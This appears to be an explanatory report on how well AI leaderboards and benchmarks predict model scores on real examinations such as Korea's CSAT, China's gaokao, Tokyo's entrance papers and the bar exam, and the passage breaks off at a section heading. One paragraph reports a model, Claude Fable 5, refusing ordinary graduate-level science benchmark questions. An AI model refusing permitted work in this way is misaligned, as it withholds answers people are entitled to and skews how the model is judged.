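# How Well General AI Leaderboards Predict Performance on Real Academic Examinations

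## Leaderboards, examinations and what prediction means

A leaderboard is a public ranking of AI models by their results on a common test. The models are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which take in text (and now usually images) and write text in reply. The test is most often a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Companies and researchers consult leaderboards when they choose a model. Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer scientists for *The Trust Paradox* and found that they deeply distrusted the rankings but still used them as a rough guide.

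Teachers or an examining board write an academic examination for students of a defined syllabus, mark it by a scheme and use it to grade them. People may reasonably expect a model at the top of a general-purpose leaderboard to do well in a university physics final or a medical entrance paper. Whether that inference is safe depends on what goes into the leaderboard score and the exam mark.

### How a leaderboard score comes about

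The Massive Multitask Language Understanding test, or MMLU, shows the procedure in its simplest form. For Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, students collected 15,908 multiple-choice questions from free sources online, in 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to law. Each question has four options. One item in high school mathematics is to say how many numbers there are in the list 25, 26, and so on up to 100, and the options are 75, 76, 22 and 23. (It is 76.)

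The tester first builds a prompt, the text that the model receives. For MMLU, it consisted of a line announcing multiple-choice questions on the subject, up to five solved examples, the new question and the word "Answer:". A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text, so the testers took whichever of A, B, C and D had the highest probability as the model's choice. They gave one point if that letter matched the reference answer, the one the benchmark treats as correct, and none otherwise. The score is the percentage of questions right. The largest version of GPT-3, the best-known model of 2020, scored 43.9%, compared with 25% for guessing. A leaderboard ranks models by this score.

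Newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a program has to find the answer in the text. The program used for MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, searched for the words "answer is" followed by a letter from A to J, then tried a second pattern, and picked an option at random if both searches failed (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024). A model that solved the problem but phrased its answer in a way that neither search matched would be scored as if it had guessed. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that exact matching of an answer against a key was the most common scoring rule.

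Small scoring decisions can greatly change a model's score and rank. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refuses some science questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 93.18% and ranked second when the testing firm Vals AI passed the refused questions to an older Claude model. When the firm used the same questions but counted refusals as failures, the score fell to 55.56% and the rank to 94th, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*.

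### The main kinds of leaderboard

MMLU, MMLU-Pro and GPQA are all multiple choice and differ mainly in how their makers keep the questions hard. To build MMLU-Pro, Wang and colleagues ran eight small models on MMLU and dropped the 5,886 questions that more than four models answered correctly. They added problems from other collections and had GPT-4-Turbo write extra wrong answers, giving most questions ten options. MMLU-Pro is therefore partly machine-written, whereas in a fully synthetic benchmark a program or a model generates the questions themselves.

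Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote GPQA's 448 questions. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that experts answered 65% of them correctly, while skilled non-experts answered 34% correctly after spending more than half an hour per question with access to the web. The 198-question Diamond subset includes only questions that two independent experts both answered correctly and most of the non-experts did not.

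Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) contains 2,500 expert-level questions from nearly a thousand contributors (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). About a quarter are multiple choice, and the rest require an exact number, word or expression. One sample question requires the number of paired tendons supported by a small oval bone in a hummingbird's tail. A language model acting as judge compares each reply with the reference answer and accepts equivalent forms, such as a fraction in place of a decimal. Contributors first tried each question on the leading models of the day, and only questions that the models failed went to human reviewers. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 logged attempts reached that stage.

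Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, rates models by users' votes rather than against reference answers. Users see two models' replies to the same prompt and vote for the one they prefer, and a statistical procedure turns the votes into ratings, much as chess federations rate players from wins and losses. The gap between two ratings gives only the chance that one model beats the other in a vote. The forum post *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* illustrates this with a mathematics test, where someone whose chance of outscoring a rival rises from 50% to 73% and then to 88% has not necessarily made two equal gains in mathematical ability. The rankings are also sensitive to small changes in the votes. Sadeghi and colleagues cite work in which removing a tiny fraction of them changed which model came first.

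Composite indices combine several benchmarks, most simply through a weighted average. One example is the Intelligence Index, which the model-testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) relaunched in October. It has nine components. Coding and office work together make up half of the weight, and HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 HLE questions, makes up a tenth.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, works differently, because few models have taken all the same tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, suppose that each model has a single capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, and that

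score = σ(a × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of the test scores 50%. The curve flattens near 100% far above that point and near 0% far below it. A computer finds the values of C, D and a that best reproduce all the known scores at once. By June 2026 the index drew on 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI set its scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

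Indices of this sort exist because single benchmarks become saturated, meaning that the best models score so near the maximum that the benchmark no longer separates them. Epoch AI estimates that this tends to happen within one to three years. MMLU was saturated by the start of 2025, with leading models above 90%. GPQA Diamond is now saturated too, as a model that scores 93% gets only 13 or 14 questions wrong. (*Sanity Checks*, from May 2026, still calls the set a meaningful discriminator for the best systems, which is hard to reconcile with so small a margin.) Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro and two mathematics sets, AIME 2025 and MATH-500, as legacy evaluations. It also lists the original HLE, but in that case the firm has moved to the refined version. The top score on the original in August 2026 was 55.5%, well short of saturation, according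 to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*.

### What an examination has that a leaderboard lacks

An invented ten-mark question from a first-year mechanics paper has a figure of a block on a slope. Part (a), worth three marks, is to draw the forces on the block. Part (b), worth four, is to find its acceleration. Part (c), worth three, is to use that acceleration to find how long the block takes to reach the bottom. A student draws the forces correctly and sets up the right equation, but makes an arithmetic error and then uses the wrong acceleration in a correct method for (c). Under a typical mark scheme, the rules by which an examiner awards marks, the student loses one mark for the error but none for its consequences, and so scores nine out of ten.

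A benchmark builder who wanted a short-form question, one whose answer is a letter, a number or a phrase, would probably keep only the time to the bottom. The same piece of work would then score zero.

Benchmark builders strip questions down like this so that a program can mark the answers. Wang and colleagues excluded questions that needed images or tables, as well as proofs and open-ended questions. Phan and colleagues allowed images, which about 14% of HLE questions need, but prohibited open-ended questions. Some benchmarks do include real examination material. Hendrycks and colleagues drew on practice questions for the United States medical licensing examination and the Graduate Record Examination, but kept to multiple choice.

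Leaderboards also lack a syllabus. An examiner chooses questions that a student who has followed the course should be able to answer, whereas HLE was built from questions that models had failed. A broad average also lets strength in one subject make up for weakness in another. GPT-3 averaged 43.9% on MMLU, but it scored 69% on US foreign policy and only 26%, about what guessing would give, on college chemistry. Predicting how GPT-3 would do on a chemistry exam would require the chemistry score rather than the average.

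Students sit an examination paper once, within a time limit. The board sets a pass mark, and a cohort of human candidates takes the same paper, so 62% can be a strong result one year and a mediocre one the next. Most leaderboards have no equivalent of these conditions. Hendrycks and colleagues did estimate human performance on MMLU, putting the 95th percentile of real candidates at around 87% for the medical licensing questions and expert performance on the whole test at 89.8%. The second figure includes educated guesses for subjects where they had no data on candidates.

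### Three kinds of validity

Researchers in psychological testing have long studied how much these differences matter. They use the term construct validity for how far a test measures the ability its makers claim to measure. Wang and colleagues suspected that models could use shortcuts to answer questions in MMLU, where each question has only three wrong options, without understanding the subject. If a model earned its physics score by spotting implausible options, that score would be a poor measure of its ability in physics.

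Ecological validity is how closely a test's tasks and conditions resemble the situation where people apply its results. A typed question with no diagram is not much like a printed exam paper full of diagrams, even if both test the same mechanics.

Predictive validity is how well scores on one measure forecast scores on another that matters. Bean and colleagues treat it, along with ecological validity, as an aspect of construct validity. They give the example of the AIME, an American school mathematics competition. Candidates sit it without calculators, so its setters choose numbers that suit hand arithmetic, and a model's success on it would not predict its performance on problems with larger numbers.

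A test can predict performance on a task it doesn't resemble. A vocabulary quiz looks nothing like a history degree, but it might identify the students who will do well in one. So listing the many things missing from leaderboards can't establish whether they predict examination results. To find out, researchers have to give the same models both tests and compare the results.

### Order and level

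A leaderboard may predict the order of models on an examination or, separately, the marks they get. In the invented table below, four models take a leaderboard test and two examinations, all scored out of 100.

| Model | Leaderboard | Examination A | Examination B |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 92 | 71 | 88 |
| Q | 90 | 62 | 91 |
| R | 88 | 55 | 87 |
| S | 86 | 41 | 89 |

On examination A, the four models rank exactly as they do on the leaderboard, but their marks average 32 points below their leaderboard scores. If the pass mark is 60, two models pass and two fail, and nobody could have predicted that split from leaderboard scores within six points of each other. On examination B, the marks are within about two points of the leaderboard scores on average, but the leaderboard order does not predict the order of the marks.

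Statisticians often express rank agreement as Kendall's tau. To calculate it, they count the pairs of models that both tests put in the same order, subtract the pairs that the tests put in opposite orders, and divide the result by the total number of pairs. Four models make six pairs. Examination A puts all six in the same order as the leaderboard, so tau is 1. Examination B puts three in the same order and three in the opposite order, so tau is 0.

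Something like the first case has happened with real tests. GPT-4o led GPT-4-Turbo by about one point on MMLU and by nine on MMLU-Pro, so their order held. But GPT-4o's score fell from 87.4% to 72.6%, even though both tests are multiple-choice and have many questions in common.

Different users need different kinds of prediction. A university choosing a model to help its students with coursework mostly needs to know how the models rank, while a lecturer who wants to know whether a chatbot could pass the take-home paper needs to know what score it would get.

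The Epoch formula puts models in the same order on every test, because a higher C always produces a higher score, but the scores themselves also depend on the test's difficulty and slope. On the scale that Ho and colleagues use, GPT-5 is at 2.65 and the older GPT-4o is at 1.77. On a test of difficulty 1.77, GPT-4o should score 50%, while GPT-5 should score about 71% if the test's slope is 1 and about 93% if it is 3. Nobody can know an examination's difficulty and slope until some models have taken it. Epoch AI warns that its index values are meaningful only for comparing models.

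### The claim and its opposite

Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), who built the benchmark *Classroom Final Exam* from real university course problems, make the sceptical case that strong performance on targeted benchmarks "does not necessarily imply systematic mastery of academic curricula". This could be true even if a leaderboard ranked models correctly on every examination, because mastery depends on how well a model performs, not on how it ranks against others. The benchmarks they mention are also fairly narrow, such as competition mathematics and chart reading. The claim therefore needs more support before it counts against a broad index.

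The opposing view is that strong models are strong at nearly everything. Epoch AI likens its index to an IQ test, a measure of some broad capability that is useful across many tasks. On benchmarks with more than 40 recorded scores, this single number accounted for 81% of the variation on average. However, the formula had already been fitted to those scores, which is easier than forecasting results on a test no model has taken. Claude models did better than the formula implied on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involved images, while Google's Gemini models showed the reverse pattern.

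Results on simple tasks are harder to reconcile with this view. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on questions that people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on single attempts, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across families of four related questions. Nearly three quarters of the wrong answers came from errors in visual perception, which physics and biology exams also require because they contain many diagrams.

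## What current models score on real examinations

The College Scholastic Ability Test (CSAT) is South Korea's national university entrance examination. Students sat the latest one on 19 November 2026, and within a day several people had tested AI models on the papers. The questions are multiple choice, except for some mathematics questions that need a numerical answer, so anyone with the official answer key can mark them.

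Jung Min-ho (2026), in *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math*, reported a trial of three chatbots on all 28 English reading questions and 46 mathematics questions from the common section and three electives. The paid model Claude Opus 5.5, set to high effort, got all 74 right, with a self-reported working time of under five minutes. The free version of Perplexity got 71 right. The free version of ChatGPT got 60 right, including all 28 in English but only 32 of the 46 in mathematics.

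Most of the lost marks came from questions the chatbots did not answer. Perplexity skipped a chart in the English paper and a function graph in mathematics, reporting that it could not reliably extract them from the PDF files. Its one wrong answer was on a question about a triangle inside a hexagonal prism. ChatGPT marked 12 of its mathematics answers as unconfirmed and got 32 of the other 34 right. An unsure student would have guessed, since a blank earns no marks.

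Jung Min-ho warns that this was not a controlled ranking, because the timings were approximate and the settings and tools differed. Claude ran Python code to check two probability questions, which no candidate sitting the exam could do. The trial also compared a paid model with two free ones, so it is much better evidence of what students would get with or without a subscription than of which company has the best model.

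A more systematic test by Gu Yugyeom, of Soonchunhyang University's software engineering department, covered the whole examination. Gu ran Korean and foreign models on every elective in Korean and mathematics, on English and Korean history, and on 17 "inquiry" subjects. The models received each question as text, with its pictures and graphs as images, and could not use search or a calculator. Gu averaged the elective scores to get a total out of 450. 이 (2026) reports in *AI로 수능 풀었더니…GPT·제미나이 '만점', 한국 모델은* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 450. Four more models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic scored at least 449.3. Three Chinese models scored between 432.7 and 438, and the best Korean model, LG's K-EXAONE 2.5, scored 414.7.

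The results are unofficial, and reasoning settings and image support varied between models, but they still show that the CSAT no longer separates the leading models. Six finished within 0.7 points of each other, too close to give a meaningful ranking for a leaderboard to predict. For lower-scoring models, the subject scores are more informative than the total. K-EXAONE scored 100 in mathematics, 98 in Korean and 96 in English, but only 70.7 out of 100 in the inquiry subjects, so its mathematics score alone was a poor guide to its inquiry score.

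A score reported only for "ChatGPT" predicts little, because the product has several models behind it. In *수능 국어 문제 AI한테 던져줬더니 단 '2분' 만에 만점 맞았다*, 김 (2026) gave the Korean language paper to Claude, which got full marks, and to ChatGPT, which got 76. ZDNet Korea, which carried 이's report, published Korean scores of 100 and 83 for two of OpenAI's models.

*CSAT perfect scorers shun spotlight amid AI cheating suspicions* (Jung Da-hyun, 2026) reports that at least three students are believed to have perfect scores. The official results are due on 11 December. These students answered only their chosen electives, whereas Gu's models took every elective.

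Models have only recently reached full marks, at least in mathematics. Pyeon, Heo and colleagues (2025), in *2026 대학수학능력시험 수학 영역에서의 대규모 언어 모델 평가*, digitised the 46 mathematics questions from South Korea's 2026 university entrance exam within two hours of their release, so that no model could have trained on them. Only one of 24 models, GPT-5 Codex, scored 100, and only with typed questions and a Korean prompt. With the GPT-5 series, raising the reasoning effort lifted the score from 82.6 to 100 but used four times as much text. Many leaderboards show this setting only in small type or not at all.

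### Papers with written answers

Multiple-choice exams are marked much like benchmarks, whatever their syllabus. Written exams are a harder test of whether a leaderboard score predicts exam performance, and people marked the answers in several sittings in 2026.

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a competition, not a course examination, but it requires full proofs, which the organisers mark. In July 2026 the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced perfect scores. InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. ШІ вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026) reports that the companies received the problems after the human contestants had finished, worked to a deadline, and sent their solutions to the organisers for marking. Xiaohongshu said that it had allowed no human intervention. Seven of the 666 human contestants got full marks. Deedy Das, an investor, then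 tested four other systems, including ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, outside the official process and reported on LinkedIn that each had scored 42 out of 42. Little more than a year earlier, most leading models had earned under 5% for their proofs on the US olympiad.

China's gaokao, the national college entrance examination, is closer to an ordinary school paper, with essays, translations and worked solutions. 羊城晚报's *广东高考放榜，大模型“高考全科”测评* (2026) reports how eight models did on the June 2026 papers in a test run by a Guangdong newspaper's education institute. The institute used each model's best web version with reasoning at the maximum, and gave each the same prompt and one attempt. Two experienced teachers marked the written answers blind, following the official rules. Claude Opus 4.8 and iFlytek's Spark X2 shared first place in the physics track with 708 out of 750. A student with that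 score would be among the top scorers whose results Guangdong does not publicize.

The models ranked differently in different subjects. Claude was joint first in the physics track but fifth in the history track, where only Spark passed 700. The totals were also close together, so a small difference in the score for an essay or a final mathematics problem could move a model several places.

The teachers' reasons for deducting marks are more useful than the ranking. Some models skipped steps in the hardest mathematics questions. Others used methods beyond the school syllabus, which can lose method marks even when the answer is right. Spark scored 15 out of 17 on the last mathematics problem, with a deduction for using notation from university mathematics. A short-answer benchmark would have given that solution full marks. Essay marks ranged from 53 to 57 out of 60. Alibaba's Qwen scored highest,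 losing one mark for length and two for a flat ending and an ordinary theme. GLM-5.2 lost seven for stock examples and shallow argument.

The exact totals call for some caution. The institute assembled the questions from several versions circulating online, and used Shandong's geography paper because it did not yet have all of Guangdong's. The write-up also singles out Spark for praise in Chinese, mathematics and the sciences, so it would be useful to have a second set of markers check the scores.

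A rough check of this kind exists for the essay, and it casts doubt on the ranking. unwire.hk (2026) relays a test in which a former secondary school teacher marked six models' essays on the Shanghai topic, about technology reshaping the imagination. DeepSeek V4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each got 66 out of 70. Qwen, which wrote the best essay in the Guangdong test, came second to last with 58, and GPT-5.5 came last with 53. The topic, the marker and some of the model versions were different from Guangdong's, but Qwen's drop still suggests that a single essay mark is weak evidence of how models rank as writers.

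AI scores on gaokao mathematics have probably reached the ceiling. 智东西's *从高考数学满分到AI辅助填志愿，国产大模型走到哪一步了？* (2026) reported that Tencent's assistant Yuanbao scored 150 out of 150 in mathematics and 142 out of 150 in Chinese, although much of the article showcases the product. A week later, 羊城晚报 published an interview in which Wu Kang, a mathematics educator, expected AI to get full marks on an ordinary gaokao mathematics paper in about a year. Two years earlier, Global Times' *AI models get poor score when tackling gaokao questions* (2024) reported that the best of seven models scored 303 out of 420 and that all seven failed mathematics.

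### Tokyo and Kyoto

The best evidence on written answers in 2026 comes from Japan, because it covers two kinds of examination in one admissions season. Applicants to national universities first take the multiple-choice Common Test and then written papers set by each university. The AI company LifePrompt gave both to ChatGPT.

ChatGPT got 97% over 15 subjects on the Common Test in January, with full marks in nine, including mathematics and chemistry. Its worst subject was Japanese, at 90%, according to Kyodo News' *ChatGPT earns perfect scores in 9 entrance exam subjects*. IntelliNews' *ChatGPT breezes through Japan’s university entrance exams* gives scores of 66% in 2024, 91% in 2025 and 97% in 2026 for the subjects that applicants to one humanities course at the University of Tokyo usually take.

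LifePrompt supplied the questions from the University of Tokyo's written papers as images, and teachers from the cram school Kawaijuku marked the essay answers, according to Kyodo News' *In Japan, ChatGPT tops 2 universities’ entrance exams*. GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 503 out of 550 for the science course that leads to medicine, where the best human candidate scored 453, and 452 for humanities, where the best human scored 434, according to Asia News Network's *ChatGPT ‘passes’ U. of Tokyo’s entrance exam with top score* (2026). The same article reports that ChatGPT's score in science mathematics rose from 38 to 120 out of 120 within a year. Better explanations contributed to the rise. Markers had faulted the 2025 solutions for thin and mistaken explanations, and found the new ones much closer to model answers.

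asiae.co.kr's *AI Models Take University of Tokyo Exam... Surpass Top Human Scores* reports that ChatGPT earned only 25% on the university's world history questions, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview earned 80%. The markers found that ChatGPT's answers showed knowledge but had weak logical connections, and some exceeded the length limit. Gemini scored seven points below ChatGPT in the science total but above it in humanities. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest of the three in Japanese history.

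A system that scored at least 90% on every multiple-choice paper scored only 25% in written history a few weeks later. Its total still beat every human candidate's, so the total was a poor guide to its performance in history. It is unclear how much of the 25% reflects the marking of a few long answers, since a score based on a handful of essays is noisy. Academic Jobs' *AI Breakthrough* reports that all three models in a separate analysis of the Tokyo papers by the cram school chain Toshin scored above 80% in both arts and science. This supports the high overall result but does not show whether the history mark is reliable.

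The results for JEE Advanced, the entrance examination for India's top engineering institutes, are for older models. Outlook Business' *Google's Gemini is IIT JEE Topper, Chinese AI Model Gets 4th Rank* describes a ByteDance report that ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro above more than a million human candidates. ByteDance develops rival models, so it had no obvious motive to favor Google's.

### Three earlier cases

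OpenAI made examinations a public measure of AI in March 2023, when its *GPT-4 Technical Report* included a long table of results on tests written for people. The results were uneven, as a few rows show.

| Examination | GPT-4's score | Percentile among human candidates, as OpenAI estimated it |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Examination (law) | 298 / 400 | about 90th |
| GRE Verbal (graduate admission) | 169 / 170 | about 99th |
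| GRE Writing | 4 / 6 | about 54th |
| AP English Literature (school) | 2 / 5 | 8th to 22nd |
| AMC 12 (school mathematics contest) | 60 / 150 | 45th to 66th |
| AMC 10 (the same, for younger pupils) | 30 / 150 | 6th to 12th |

GPT-4's score of 298 on the bar exam was a clear pass, but any claim that a model "beats 90% of candidates" depends on which candidates it is compared with. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) found that GPT-4's reported percentile was based on February sittings in Illinois. Many people who sit the bar in February have already failed in July, so they score lower than candidates in general. Martínez estimated that GPT-4 was at about the 62nd percentile overall and the 42nd on the essays among first-time candidates, and at about the 48th and the 15th among those who passed. Martínez reproduced GPT-4's multiple-choice score but questioned the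 essay score because the marking had departed from the bar examiners' own procedure.

*Could ChatGPT get an engineering degree?* (Borges, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on text-only assessment questions from 50 courses at EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, using eight ways of prompting. GPT-4 answered 65.8% of the questions correctly on average. For 85.1% of them, at least one of the eight prompts produced a correct answer, but this figure is an upper limit because a student would need to know which answer to trust. GPT-4 marked most of the open answers, with people checking a sample, and the study left out project work. Even so, 65.8% would be enough to pass the examined part of many courses, and the model that scored it is now more than three years old.

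In *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues (2024) submitted unedited GPT-4 answers for 33 invented psychology students in five undergraduate modules at the University of Reading, without the examiners' knowledge. Students took the examinations at home, unsupervised, and wrote short answers for some and essays for others. Markers raised no concern about 94% of the AI scripts. On average, the AI scripts received grades about half a classification band above those of real students, except in one final-year module, where the real students did better.

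In most of the other sittings, teachers may have marked a script too harshly or too generously because they knew it came from a model. At Reading, the models' scripts went through the same marking as everyone else's, so the comparison with human candidates is unusually fair, though it covers only one subject in one department.

### What a pass by a model shows

People conclude that someone who passes a bar examination can probably do some legal work, although the exam tests very little of it. Examiners don't have to test whether candidates can read a client's letter, notice a missing fact or explain a clause in plain words, because human candidates who have learned enough law to answer the exam questions have usually learned these skills too.

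Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argued in *Did ChatGPT Really Pass Graduate-Level Exams?* (2023) that the regularity need not hold for language models. ChatGPT had earned high praise for an answer in a business school examination. Mitchell wrote a new question that tested the same idea in a different setting, and ChatGPT got it wrong. With a human student, the first answer would have been good evidence about the second. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a related case in *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* (2023). Professional examinations overweight knowledge of the subject, which is where language models are strong, and underweight practical skills. A lawyer's job is not to answer bar questions all day. They recommended studying professionals who use the tools in their actual work. (They also suspected that GPT-4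 had met some test questions in training, which is a separate problem.)

A model's score on one exam may not predict its score on another, even where a teacher would expect it to. In OpenAI's own table, GPT-4 scored 60 on the AMC 12 but 30 on the AMC 10, which is the easier contest. A blank AMC 10 paper would score 37.5, because unanswered questions earn some credit. K-EXAONE is a milder and more recent example, with full marks in mathematics but 70.7 in the inquiry subjects.

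A small Korean trial raises a different doubt about whether a correct answer shows the skill that the question was written to test. 장 (2026), in *지문없이 문제만 보여줬는데도…AI, 수능 문제 다 맞혀냈다*, gave an AI model four literature questions from the previous year's CSAT without the literary texts. The model answered all four correctly by reasoning from the options alone. Four questions from a year-old paper are weak evidence, and skilled human candidates also eliminate options. But if candidates can pass a reading test without seeing the texts, it is a questionable measure of reading ability for both people and AI models.

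The reply to Mitchell, Narayanan and Kapoor is that many uses of an examination score require no inference about untested skills. An examination measures performance on its own syllabus, by its own mark scheme. A lecturer who wants to know whether a chatbot can pass the take-home paper needs only to see it produce a passing script, whatever it would do in a law office. A student using a model to check worked chemistry solutions cares mostly about chemistry questions of that kind. The Reading trial measures examination performance about as directly as anyone could ask for.

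The reply is right, but its scope is narrower than it may seem. A score on one year's paper is useful mainly for predicting the score on next year's, and that prediction assumes that the model handles new questions on the syllabus as well as the ones it got. The evidence for this assumption has improved considerably since 2023. Mitchell's example used a single reworded question and an early version of ChatGPT. The strongest models have now done well on new papers in Korea, Japan and China, each written by people who did not intend to reuse old questions. It is therefore hard to argue that their passes would not carry over to new questions on the same syllabuses. The original argument still holds that passing a law exam does not show competence as a lawyer.

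### Where a gap in level could remain

The strongest models reach the top of the scale in every CSAT subject and come very close to it on the Common Test. They also reach it on the Olympiad, where organisers mark full proofs, and appear to do so on the Tokyo and gaokao mathematics papers. On these exams, a high leaderboard position predicts a model's score well enough, and the order among the leading models hardly matters.

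Models still lose marks in written humanities. GPT-5.2 scored 452 out of 550 at Tokyo, more than any human candidate. The 708 in the gaokao's physics track was 42 short of full marks, and some of those marks were lost in essays. Models released since both sittings may lose fewer, but markers will go on disagreeing about essays, so full marks there may never become routine. Lower-ranked models lose far more. Four Korean models in Gu's test scored between 352.8 and 414.7 on a paper where the leaders lost at most 0.7 points, and a free chatbot that could not read a graph lost marks that a paid one earned. Anyone choosing a cheap or local model, or setting a history paper with long answers, still has good reason to test the model on the relevant paper first.

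## Why a high overall correlation says little about the best models

A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on the others. The standard measure of this is the correlation coefficient, r, which is 1 when scores on two tests fall on a rising straight line and 0 when they show no straight-line trend. Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* reports a median of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, calculated from models' ranks rather than their scores. Two benchmarks of the same type, such as coding, typically correlate at 0.79, and two of different types at 0.68. A mathematics benchmark therefore predicts how models rank at coding only somewhat less well than another coding benchmark does.

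These correlations are the best reason to expect a leaderboard to predict examination results, but they come from comparing old models with new ones and small models with large ones. Someone choosing a model for academic work is usually comparing a few models near the top.

### The general factor

When every test in a set correlates with every other, one number per model can replace much of the table of scores. Statisticians call the quantity that number estimates a general factor. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) found that a general factor explained 65.6% of the variation across 12 tests. Scores on a set of mathematics questions correlated most strongly with it. The general factor alone did not quite account for the results, so they added a narrower factor for knowledge, reading and writing.

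Studies of newer models give higher shares. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on 10 benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) reports 79.4% on 12 benchmarks, using 96 entries from the July 2026 Artificial Analysis leaderboard, where a model run at two reasoning settings counts as two entries. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks, but it also reports a correlation of only 0.04 between MMLU-Pro and HumanEval, a coding test. That correlation may come from as few as five models.

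Some of this evidence involves real examinations. *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024) tested models in Danish on eight kinds of task, and a single component explained 75% of the variation. The task that contributed most to that component was a multiple-choice set that included questions from Danish citizenship tests.

Zan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can the capability of Large Language Models be described by human ability?*, used a clustering procedure to group benchmarks that ranked 52 models similarly. The models all had fewer than 10 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Six examination-style benchmarks fell into one cluster. Five of them, including MMLU and two Chinese counterparts, had rank correlations above 0.7 with one another. The sixth, GAOKAO-Bench, consists of gaokao questions. It correlated positively with the rest, but Zan and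 colleagues left it out of the claim about 0.7, presumably because at least one of its correlations was lower. The exception was a real school-leaving examination, which is evidence against the optimistic view, though weak evidence because it comes from one benchmark and a set of small, now dated models.

The same study found that tests labeled as measuring the same ability can rank models differently. HellaSwag and PIQA, two tests of common sense, produced similar rankings, but their correlations with a third, SIQA, were only 0.2 and 0.058.

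Benchmark scores tend to rise together, and the reason matters for predicting results on an examination that no model has yet taken. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* gives two possible explanations. Models may have one underlying ability that raises all their scores when it improves. Or they may have many separate abilities, which developers improve together because customers want them all. Benchmark tables would look much the same either way. But if the abilities are separate, a leaderboard may fail to predict results on a syllabus that developers have neglected.

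Epoch AI found slight evidence for separate abilities. After the general factor, the strongest pattern in its data was that Claude models were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. This pattern was only borderline significant. Zhu used the remaining benchmarks to predict scores on four benchmarks of professional and computer-based work, first with one factor and then with three. Using three factors reduced the squared error by only 0.037, on a scale where the scores' variance is 1, and three factors predicted worse than one when Zhu switched from linear methods to ones based on decision trees. A single index evidently captures most of what these benchmarks have in common.

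### Comparing only the leaders

Among children aged five to fifteen, shoe size correlates with reading ability because both increase with age. Among ten-year-olds, the correlation nearly disappears. Release date has a similar effect on correlations between AI models' test scores. Epoch AI cites a benchmark whose entries run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Almost any test would put models that far apart in the same order. Model size can also have this effect, so Zan and colleagues compared only small models with one another.

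In Zhu's data, release date alone accounts for about half of the variation in the general factor. When Zhu subtracted each benchmark's trend over time and repeated the analysis, the factor's share of the variation that the benchmarks have in common fell by 14.9 percentage points, from 74.5% to about 60%. Much of the general factor therefore remains after the correction. The part that disappears reflects real improvement in newer models, but it doesn't help anyone choose between two models released in the same month.

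We can derive how much the correlation drops when the comparison narrows to the best models. Suppose a model's examination mark is a straight-line prediction from its leaderboard score plus an error unrelated to that score. If we rescale both tests so that each has a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1 across all models, the variance of the examination marks, which is the square of their standard deviation, is also 1. The prediction contributes r² of that variance and the error contributes 1 − r², where r is the correlation across all models.

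Now keep only the leading models. Let u be the spread of their leaderboard scores divided by the spread among all models. The variance of the prediction shrinks to r²u², but the variance of the error stays at 1 − r². The correlation within the smaller group is the spread of the predictions divided by the spread of the marks:

r′ = r·u / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

Statisticians call this effect range restriction. If r is 0.9 and the leaders' scores have a quarter of the full spread, then r′ = 0.225 / 0.49, or about 0.46. The table gives other cases.

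| Correlation among all models | Leaders have half the spread | A quarter | A tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.10 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.9 means that two tests put about 86% of pairs of models in the same order. A correlation of 0.46 lowers this to about 65%, compared with 50% for guessing.

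Predictions of the level of a model's examination marks are affected much less. Suppose that marks have a standard deviation of 20 points across all models, and that r is 0.9. A forecast from the leaderboard will typically miss by about 9 points, and under the formula's assumptions this is as true for a leading model as for any other. But the forecasts for the leading models will have a spread of only 4.5 points, so the predicted differences between them will typically be smaller than the errors.

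The assumption of a constant error fails near full marks. Six models nearly tied on the latest CSAT, so a forecast of almost full marks would have been right for any of them. Conversely, when a leaderboard is saturated, several models may score about 93% on it and still differ a good deal on a harder exam, and their leaderboard scores would not predict the difference.

### Noise in both tests

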